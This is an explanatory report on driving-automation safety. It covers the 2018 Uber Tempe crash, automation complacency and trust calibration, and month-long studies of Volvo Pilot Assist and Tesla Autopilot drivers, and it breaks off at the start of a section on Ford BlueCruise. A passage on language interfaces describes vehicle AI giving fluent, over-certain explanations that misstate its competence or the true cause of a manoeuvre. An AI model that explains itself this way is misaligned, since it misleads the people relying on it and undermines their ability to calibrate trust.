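# Self-driving car safety, language interfaces and driver trust

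## How a car perceives, plans and is supervised: the 2018 Tempe crash as an example

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving, which includes steering, controlling the speed, monitoring the road and reacting to what is on it. Some are privately owned cars whose software holds the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead while the owner watches. Others are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The car's safety depends on its sensors and software and, if a person still has to supervise, on how closely that person watches. People tend to watch less when they trust the car more. Their trust depends on how the car drives, when it warns them, what its maker calls it and, in a growing number of cars, what it communicates in words.

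On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data log and video from a camera that faced the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) could therefore show on a single timeline what the sensors detected, what the software predicted and where the operator was looking. This timeline makes the crash a useful first example, although the software is long out of date.

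### Levels of automation

Engineers and regulators classify these cars using a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels: No Driving Automation (Level 0), Driver Assistance (Level 1), Partial Driving Automation (Level 2), Conditional Driving Automation (Level 3), High Driving Automation (Level 4) and Full Driving Automation (Level 5).

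The levels differ mainly in how much work they leave to the person in the driver's seat, as a one-page chart from SAE International (2021) shows. At Level 0 the car offers only warnings and momentary help. A Level 1 system steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 system does both. Through Level 2 the human is still the driver and must supervise constantly, steering, braking or accelerating whenever safety requires it. A Level 3 system drives by itself under limited conditions, but the person must take over when prompted. Levels 4 and 5 never require a takeover. Level 4 works only under set conditions, such as within a mapped district, while Level 5 works everywhere. In ordinary use, "driver assistance" mostly means Level 2, and "automated driving" means Levels 3 to 5.

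A test car can be hard to place on this scale. Uber's software did the whole driving task on a mapped route, changing lanes and stopping at traffic lights, and the NTSB described its intended level as Level 4. But the software was unfinished, so the operator had to watch the road as closely as the driver of a Level 2 car.

### From perception to a planned path

Most driving systems have been built as a chain. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual links as object detection, motion prediction and trajectory planning, which engineers develop and tune separately. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning then chooses a trajectory, the positions and speeds the car should follow over the next few seconds. The simplest trajectory is a list of points on the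 ground, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each with a time at which the car should be there. A final stage converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The weakness of a chain of stages is that each stage relies on the output of the one before it and inherits its errors. If the prediction stage puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, the planner cannot avoid them. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason researchers have moved towards single networks that go straight from images to a trajectory, though they add that such networks are opaque.

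Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and computers to a Volvo XC90. The car had a lidar on its roof, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and eight radars and eleven cameras around its body. The software combined their data and classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, explains how the software used an object's class to predict its path, including two rules that matter for understanding the crash.

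The software assigned each object a goal based on its class. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal. The software could still predict a crossing path from the person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

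The other rule was that the software discarded an object's tracking history, the record of its earlier positions, whenever the object's class changed. The software predicted the object's path partly from that history. Velocity cannot be measured from a single position, so each change of class removed the evidence that the object was moving and in which direction.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 in the evening the Volvo was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the computer had been driving for about 19 minutes. The speed limit on North Mill Avenue was 45 mph. Herzberg, who was 49, was walking across the road from the central median, pushing a bicycle at her side. There was no crosswalk where she crossed; the nearest was 380 feet further north. The log that the NTSB examined contains these entries:

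| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between standing still and along the left lane |
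| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, although the sensors registered her when the car was about 350 feet away and the software tracked her until the impact. The log shows no sensor or system failure. The software went wrong in classifying her and then in using that classification to predict her path.

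In the entries between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds, the software alternated between two errors. After each change of class, it had no history for the object and predicted that it would stay where it was. When a class lasted a little longer, the software applied the lane goal and predicted that the object would travel along the left lane, parallel to the Volvo. But Herzberg was moving at a right angle to that lane. Neither predicted path crossed the Volvo's, so the planner had no predicted collision to avoid.

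At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had classified her as "other" again, so it predicted that she would stay still and planned a path around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds, it reclassified her as a bicycle and predicted that her path would be fully in the Volvo's lane. The software registered an emergency only at this point, when the car could no longer go around her. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

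These figures differ slightly from those first made public. In May 2018, Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary account that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact and had first classified Herzberg as an unknown object. The final report changed the time to 1.2 seconds and found that radar had detected her earlier, when the system classified her as a vehicle.

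People crossing a city street away from a crosswalk are a common hazard. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training course had operators practise for such encounters with motorised dummies. But the NTSB found that Uber's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

### The one-second delay

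Uber had set limits on how hard the software could brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, above 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

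If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software braked up to the limits when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

At Tempe, the software suppressed braking from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and then the alert sounded. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Removing the delay alone would probably not have let the software stop the car in time, because at a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Immediate braking could still have reduced the impact speed.

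Uber introduced the delay because it feared false alarms, with good reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency occurs once every 10,000 miles and the software wrongly detects one every 100 miles. About 99% of detected emergencies would then be false, and braking hard for each one would endanger the traffic behind. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in an unfinished system. It objected to combining the delay with a policy of not braking to make a crash less severe, when there were few other safeguards against a collision.

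The Volvo's own safety equipment could have served as a backup. The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber first said this would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Volvo and Uber later told the NTSB more specifically that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo then simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results call for some caution because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a real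 XC90 and a dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had dropped action suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and left the Volvo systems on. Its software now kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar scene, because Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about. The result does support the diagnosis that the rules on goals and memory were at fault, since those are what Uber changed.

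### The operator

With the Volvo systems off and the software's response limited, the operator was the main protection left. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Two people had shared this work until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

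The camera showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. Her longest downward look of the evening lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no such interaction.

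An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB acknowledged that even a careful driver might not have noticed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still in a curve. From 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and she was in plain view under street lighting. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. The agency estimated that the operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see her and begin to respond.

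The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal blame, and others may rank the causes differently.

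### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system by someone who expects it to work. Researchers knew about it long before automated cars existed. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation so much that monitoring fails, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms from systems whose designers had not considered how rare the real event was. Uber's engineers were trying to avoid the problem of false alarms when they suppressed the brakes, but this made the car depend more on a human monitor who was prone to overreliance.

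Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The competing task can be legitimate. When Uber removed the second operator, it gave the remaining one a tablet to use, so that operator sometimes had a reason to look away from the road.

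Better automation makes complacency worse. The NTSB, drawing on earlier laboratory work, noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the computer driving, or roughly 800 miles. Each uneventful mile was evidence that the system could cope, and each glance away that had no consequence was evidence that looking away was safe. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane every few minutes is constantly reminded to watch, but one whose car errs once in several thousand miles may have lost the habit of looking by the time the error comes. Slides hosted by NASA describe the same relation for automation in general, stating that the more of a task it does, the greater the benefit while it works and the greater the trouble when it fails.

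So an improvement in the software does not make the car and supervisor together safer by the same amount. If the software makes half as many dangerous errors but the supervisor catches only half as large a share of them as before, much of the gain is lost. Field studies of drivers have since tried to measure how strong this effect is on ordinary roads.

The NTSB called the operator's use of her phone to stream television deliberate, but also a typical effect of complacency. The distinction between complacency and rule-breaking matters less for prevention than it may seem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the videos and usually did so after someone had reported a problem. With 254 operators at Tempe alone, finding 18 cases with so few checks suggests that phone use was a predictable result of the job. Such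 jobs result from what Parasuraman and Riley called automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate without regard for human performance and leave the operator whatever the machine does not do.

### Trust and reliance

Nobody knows whether the operator trusted the car too much. The camera recorded where she looked, but nobody measured what she believed about the software.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the automation switched on or looking away. In the paper's model, beliefs about a system shape trust, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect this process. A tired driver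 may therefore rely on a system without trusting it much, and a nervous passenger may keep a hand near the wheel despite trusting the system on reflection. Because a questionnaire measures trust and an eye-tracking camera measures reliance, a change in one does not prove a change in the other.

Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is low when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity describes whether a person trusts the system as a whole or judges each function separately. A well-calibrated operator at Tempe would have trusted the Volvo to hold its lane and stop at red lights, but would have trusted it very little to handle a person crossing in the dark between junctions. Seventy-three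 laps would have taught her to trust it with the routine tasks, but she could have learned about this weakness only by encountering the rare case or from someone with access to the engineers' knowledge.

Calibration therefore depends on information, and the car gave the operator little of it. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but not the object classifications, which changed every few tenths of a second and were only recorded in the log. According to the slides hosted by NASA, transparency (letting people see what the automation is doing) can reduce the harm when automation fails without losing the benefit when it works. Designers who want a car to explain itself hope for much the same effect.

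### Where language enters, and over-confident behaviour

A language interface is any channel that lets a driving system, or someone dealing with it, state, explain, question or change the system's decisions in words. Uber's car had no such interface, but newer cars have them in three places.

The planning software itself may write text. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both sentences and a trajectory. Hu and colleagues distinguish designs where a single model does everything from those where a slower language model writes guidance and a separate planner produces the trajectory. They list interpretability as an advantage of both. Researchers have to test whether the text influences the trajectory at all.

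The cabin assistant that talks to the people in the car may be a separate program from the one that drives, with little or no access to the planner's data, and still answer questions about why the car slowed down. Occupants hear only one voice, so they can easily assume it comes from the program that drives. Phrasing can also change how readily people accept a machine's advice, even when the quality of the advice stays the same. Lee and See cite experiments on computers in general in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones.

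The remaining channel connects the car to remote staff in an operations centre. When a driverless taxi's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can send them a question, and they answer or offer guidance. By 2021 the practice was common enough for SAE International to include remote technologies in its revised definitions (Oitzman, 2021, *SAE clarifies autonomous driving level definitions*). Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped or can wait, but an emergency that lasts 1.2 seconds leaves no time to ask for help.

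Each of these channels could improve calibration by telling people what the system cannot do, but could also make it worse. Over-confident behaviour means signalling more competence than the system has. It is a property of the system and its maker, whereas overtrust is a property of the person. Either can occur without the other, since a driver may disbelieve a car that overstates its competence or overtrust one that does not.

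A car's explanations can sound too certain, as when it gives a fluent and definite reason for a manoeuvre that had some other cause. A product name can also overstate a car's abilities before anyone drives it. The NTSB warned that names such as ProPilot, Pilot Assist and Autopilot can add to public confusion about how much a car can do. It also observed that people commonly called cars "self-driving" when no self-driving production car was on US roads.

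The way a car drives is harder to recognize as a signal. Uber designed its software to change speed and direction smoothly. While the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, the Volvo held between 44 and 45 mph and stayed on the same path, just as it would have on an empty road. A human driver who could not tell whether the shape ahead was a car or a bicycle would probably have eased off the accelerator, and a passenger would have felt the car slow.

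The last form is a missing warning. The operator did respond to warnings. Earlier on the same trip, the Volvo sounded an alert because its system was about to disengage, and she took the wheel 3 seconds later. At that speed, an alert at the start of the suppressed second would have come far too late. With 3 seconds to react and 2.1 to stop, she would have needed it more than 5 seconds before impact, when the software had detected an object but could not classify it. A useful warning would have had to report that uncertainty, at the risk of many false alarms. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat wrong advice and missing advice as separate kinds of error. They link wrong advice to automation bias, the readiness to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it, and missing advice to complacency, in which a person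 takes silence to mean that all is well.

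## Two month-long studies of drivers using Volvo Pilot Assist and Tesla Autopilot

The operator at Tempe was a paid employee in an unfinished test car, so her behaviour may not be typical of people driving for their own purposes. Researchers have to record ordinary drivers for weeks to learn whether they also stop watching as they get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit US research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published two such studies in September 2024. In both, volunteers used a borrowed car as their own for about a month while cameras filmed them. Both cars had Level 2 driver assistance, which the driver must supervise.

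### Volvo Pilot Assist

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) followed 29 Boston-area drivers in two 2017 Volvo S90 sedans. The cars' Pilot Assist system combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with lane centering, which steers continuously to stay in the middle of the lane. Drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. If a sensor detects no turning force (torque) on the wheel for some time, the car displays and sounds a warning.

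Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, although the researchers had not asked them to. The researchers therefore analysed three groups:

- Group A (10 drivers) used the original software.
- Group B (10 drivers) drove after an update in June 2017, which kept the automatic steering active in places where it had previously dropped out, such as curves and exits without lane lines.
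- Group C (9 drivers) drove after a further update in July 2018, which made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent in colour and sound.

Analysts coded the video for visual-manual activities, meaning tasks that occupy the eyes or hands. These included holding or operating a phone, using the centre screen or the buttons on the steering wheel, eating, drinking, grooming and reading. They counted only activities that lasted at least half a second, and separately recorded whether both hands were off the wheel. They used only footage from interstates and similar limited-access roads at speeds above 25 mph, and left out video too dark to code. This left 138.8 hours of driving, or about 8,600 miles.

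The study compares the odds of distraction, which are the time spent distracted divided by the time not distracted. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. If a range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Group and period | Distracted, manual driving | Distracted, Pilot Assist | Odds ratio |
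|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

The odds ratios come from a statistical model, so they do not follow exactly from the percentages. In the first fortnight, groups A and B were less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but their distraction under Pilot Assist more than tripled in the second. Group A also drove with both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its Pilot Assist time in the second fortnight, up from 0.5%, whereas group B almost never did. Adaptive cruise control without automatic steering produced smaller and less consistent changes.

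IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the press release for both studies, states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This is true of the second fortnight, but over the whole month it is true only of group C. Weighted by hours driven, the percentages show that group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%. The evidence from these two groups is therefore about a change over time, and it rests on very little driving. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist use, during which drivers were distracted for roughly nine minutes.

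### Why group C was distracted from the start

Group C's distraction with Pilot Assist was already high in the first fortnight and hardly changed. The software is one possible reason, but the researchers had also changed the recruitment and training. They recruited the last nine drivers for heavier motorway use, at least 100 miles a week. Groups A and B had heard mostly Volvo's scripts, which emphasised where the system works and its limits. Group C heard about the potential benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the system before they tried it.

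The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that group C may have changed faster because its drivers were often on roads where Pilot Assist works well. The hours of use fit this explanation. In the analysed video from the first two weeks, drivers in group C used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. If drivers need only a few uneventful trips to relax, group C could have stopped being cautious within days, and a two-week average would not show this.

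The training could have had a similar effect, since telling people about a system's benefits rather than its limits can raise their trust in it. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because every driver in group C had both the new training and the heavier exposure.

Across all driving modes, group C spent 9.0% of the time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one. A driver holding a phone has one hand occupied but may still be looking ahead. The percentages for group C therefore show that drivers felt free to do other things, but they are weaker evidence of where the drivers were looking.

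### Tesla Autopilot

In the Tesla study, *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people a 2020 Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The researchers studied the car's attention reminders and how drivers adapted to them.

Autopilot used torque on the steering wheel to measure attention. If it detected none for a while, a small picture of hands on a wheel appeared on the central display with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. This first warning was silent and lasted up to about 15 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, the car sounded one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down. It then locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

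The group drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. That is one every 3.2 miles, or about one every three minutes at 60 mph. Nearly all of them (3,786) ended at the silent stage, while 72 escalated and 16 of those ended in a lockout. The rates changed over the month:

| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
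| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers triggered the first reminder more often but let it escalate less often. They had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and what would happen next. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the last column mostly shows one person learning. The numbers of escalated warnings are also small, and only the difference between the first and fourth weeks is statistically significant.

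Researchers coded video of the ten seconds before each warning, the warning itself and the ten seconds after it. Around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on non-driving activities. In both weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but in the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

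### Why torque is a poor measure of attention

A torque sensor registers movement of the wheel, and a resting hand may not move it enough. Where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was already on the wheel, as Tesla required, at the start of 52% of the silent reminders. This share fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth, when most reminders went to drivers with both hands off the wheel.

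Drivers could stop a reminder without looking at the road. They nudged the wheel by hand in 63% of cases, turned a dial on it in 14%, and moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body in 3%. Silent reminders also drew their eyes to the display, so the share of time they spent looking at the road dropped from 77% before a reminder to 56% during it, then recovered.

The system could thus warn a driver who was watching traffic with a light grip on the wheel, but not one who was reading a phone and nudging the wheel with a knee. According to IIHS, its president, David Harkey, described the result as a reminder of how people learn, since drivers trained to treat a regular nudge of the wheel as paying attention will nudge it regularly.

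The reminders did change behaviour, however, and Mueller and colleagues conclude from the fall in escalations that well-designed safeguards could teach safer habits. The drivers also replaced some long lapses with more frequent short ones. This may be a partial gain, because crash risk rises the longer a driver looks away, but if the lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use. It is unclear from these data which effect was larger.

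### Limits of the two studies

Fourteen drivers, or groups of nine and ten, are too few to estimate how common a behaviour is among all owners. The Tesla study also lost many observations to darkness and sunglasses, with eye-glance data missing for about a third of the silent reminders and 42 of the 72 escalated warnings. The researchers coded behaviour only around warnings, so they did not measure how attention changed over whole trips.

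In the Volvo study, distraction during manual driving also rose in the second fortnight for groups A and C, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to the car or the cameras. In group A, distraction rose far more with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, which suggests that the automation had an additional effect, though the margin of error was wide.

The drivers also chose when to switch the systems on. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, studied this choice with 16 people in a simulator. In their model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and mental workload, and uses the automation if trust is high enough, risk is low enough or workload is high enough. Most participants whom the model fitted well chose based on trust, perceived risk or both. The simulated car had Level 3 automation,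 so it is only loosely comparable to the Volvo and Tesla systems. But if drivers of real cars also switch automation on when the road seems safe, they do so at times when they might have picked up a phone anyway. The Volvo analysis compared similar types of road but did not match stretches for traffic or weather.

Selection can also happen over time. Some drivers try a system, dislike it and stop using it, so the later data come increasingly from people who trust it. This would raise average distraction with the system on even if no individual driver's behavior had changed.

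Together, the studies are good evidence that some drivers become less attentive within weeks and that a torque sensor does not prevent it, but they do not reliably show how large the effect is.

### Studies in which attention held up

*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review by the consultancy Exponent, reports mixed results from other research on attention. It cites a 2018 study by Shutko and colleagues in which people using a Tesla with Autopilot kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time, about the same as in manual driving. In a 2020 study by Morando and colleagues, however, 64% of glances were at the road ahead with Level 2 automation, compared with 76% without it.

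More recent work is similarly divided. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, an experiment published in 2026, drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change over five drives. Those who had experienced the system's limits looked at the instrument cluster more often, which suggests that they were checking its status. Five experimental drives may be too few for habits to form, but the result shows that drivers don't always become less attentive with repeated use.

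The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports signs of greater attention. A test of mental workload indicated that drivers were working harder with Level 2 automation than without it, perhaps because they were watching the road more closely or because supervising the automation took extra effort. These measurements came from planned experimental sessions, whereas the Volvo drivers were on their own errands and could eat while driving.

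Data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles come closer to everyday driving. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) used eye-tracking records from these cars to test a model of how long drivers look at something inside the car. The model overestimated how much lane centering affected these glances. The drivers included company employees on their commutes, who may know the system's weaknesses better than a new owner.

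### Cameras and shared steering

A camera aimed at the driver's face tracks attention more closely than steering-wheel torque does. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, Cadillac's Super Cruise uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road, and Tesla's Autopilot has done so since 2021. This makes the Tesla study partly out of date, but it is unclear by how much. Mueller and colleagues write that Autopilot's monitoring did not use the camera at the time of their study, yet some of their cars ran software with 2022 version numbers.

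Cameras can also miss things. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all the requirements for driver monitoring. BMW's did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. Two Ford systems did react, but they failed to detect that the driver's hands were busy with something else. A Ford camera monitor also failed before a fatal crash. The IIHS tests measured what a monitor detects, so they do not show whether drivers monitored by a camera stay attentive for months or learn what it misses, as the Tesla drivers learned when the torque reminders would come.

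Another approach is to let the driver do some of the steering. In many cars, turning the wheel switches lane centering off, so it is easiest to leave the wheel alone. Cooperative steering lets the driver make small adjustments within the lane while the system stays on. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed owners of Ford and Nissan cars, which had this feature, and of Tesla and General Motors cars, which did not. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners with cooperative steering were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-off in situations that most drivers would find unnerving.

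This is a large difference, but it concerns what people said they would do, and buyers of different brands may differ in other ways. The Volvo study offers limited evidence about behaviour. Volvo told the researchers that its updates let drivers steer more before lane centering became inactive. Group C, which drove after both updates, let go of the wheel for about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its second fortnight. Volvo considered this consistent with the design, although the stronger warnings may also have contributed. Even though drivers in group C kept their hands on the wheel more, they had the most visual-manual distraction of any group.

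### Effects on crash rates

Neither month-long study measured crashes, so neither shows whether distraction makes partial automation dangerous overall or whether the car's steady steering and following distance compensate for the distraction. To find out, researchers have to compare crash rates, which is difficult because public crash records seldom show whether the system was on.

Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues with different equipment in 17 states (IIHS, 2024). Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with only forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, those that also had adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer, and those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. ProPILOT Assist therefore seemed to add a further benefit.

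The apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where the system offers little convenience and its lane centering works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle. If the automation had prevented the crashes, the benefit should have been greatest on fast roads, where people use it most. Cicchino also found that the benefit was largest in the dark and that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Better headlights or different drivers could explain much of the apparent benefit. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

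Lennox and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, because every statistically significant crash result they found pointed to a reduction in risk. Part of the disagreement is over what to compare. They count BMW insurance data as showing a reduction relative to cars without Level 2 technology. IIHS, using the same data, attributes the reduction to emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and reports that BMW's partial automation added no significant benefit. The IIHS comparison is better for judging whether partial automation itself helps, because buyers can get emergency braking without it.

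Carmakers' figures on actual use have a different problem, which is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined one manufacturer's claim that its cars crashed 43% less often with Level 2 automation than with Level 1. After he adjusted for freeway driving, the difference shrank to 10%. Lennox and colleagues applied his method to later Tesla data and still found a statistically significant advantage for Autopilot, but the method cannot account for every difference between when drivers use Autopilot and when they do not.

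The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, studied cars from model years 2015 to 2023. Its November 2025 report, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, reported a significant reduction in relevant injury crashes for cars with lane centering. This is the best evidence so far in favour of the technology, because the study covers newer cars and measures injury crashes. However, it relied on manufacturers' records of each car's equipment, so it could not show whether lane centering was on when a car crashed or avoided crashing.

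Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, compared with a US average of 0.7 million. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that such comparisons do not use matched cars or drivers.

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that partial automation itself lowers crash rates, and the crash studies do not show that it raises them. By July 2026, Harkey was telling WTOP News that such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", but still worried that they would encourage distraction (*New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*, 2026). A firmer answer would require logs of when each system was on, linked to crashes and to comparable manual driving on the same roads. Carmakers hold most of those logs.

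## Ford BlueCruise: two fatal crashes in hands-free driving

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. It uses a camera, not a torque sensor, to check that they are looking at the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E electric cars driving in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, eight days apart, and three people died.

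Investigators could interview neither Ford driver. The account in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) therefore rests largely on data from the cars' own recorders:

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 pm | 3 March 2024, 3:16 am |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
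| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Lighting | Street lights covering all lanes | Little direct light at the crash site |
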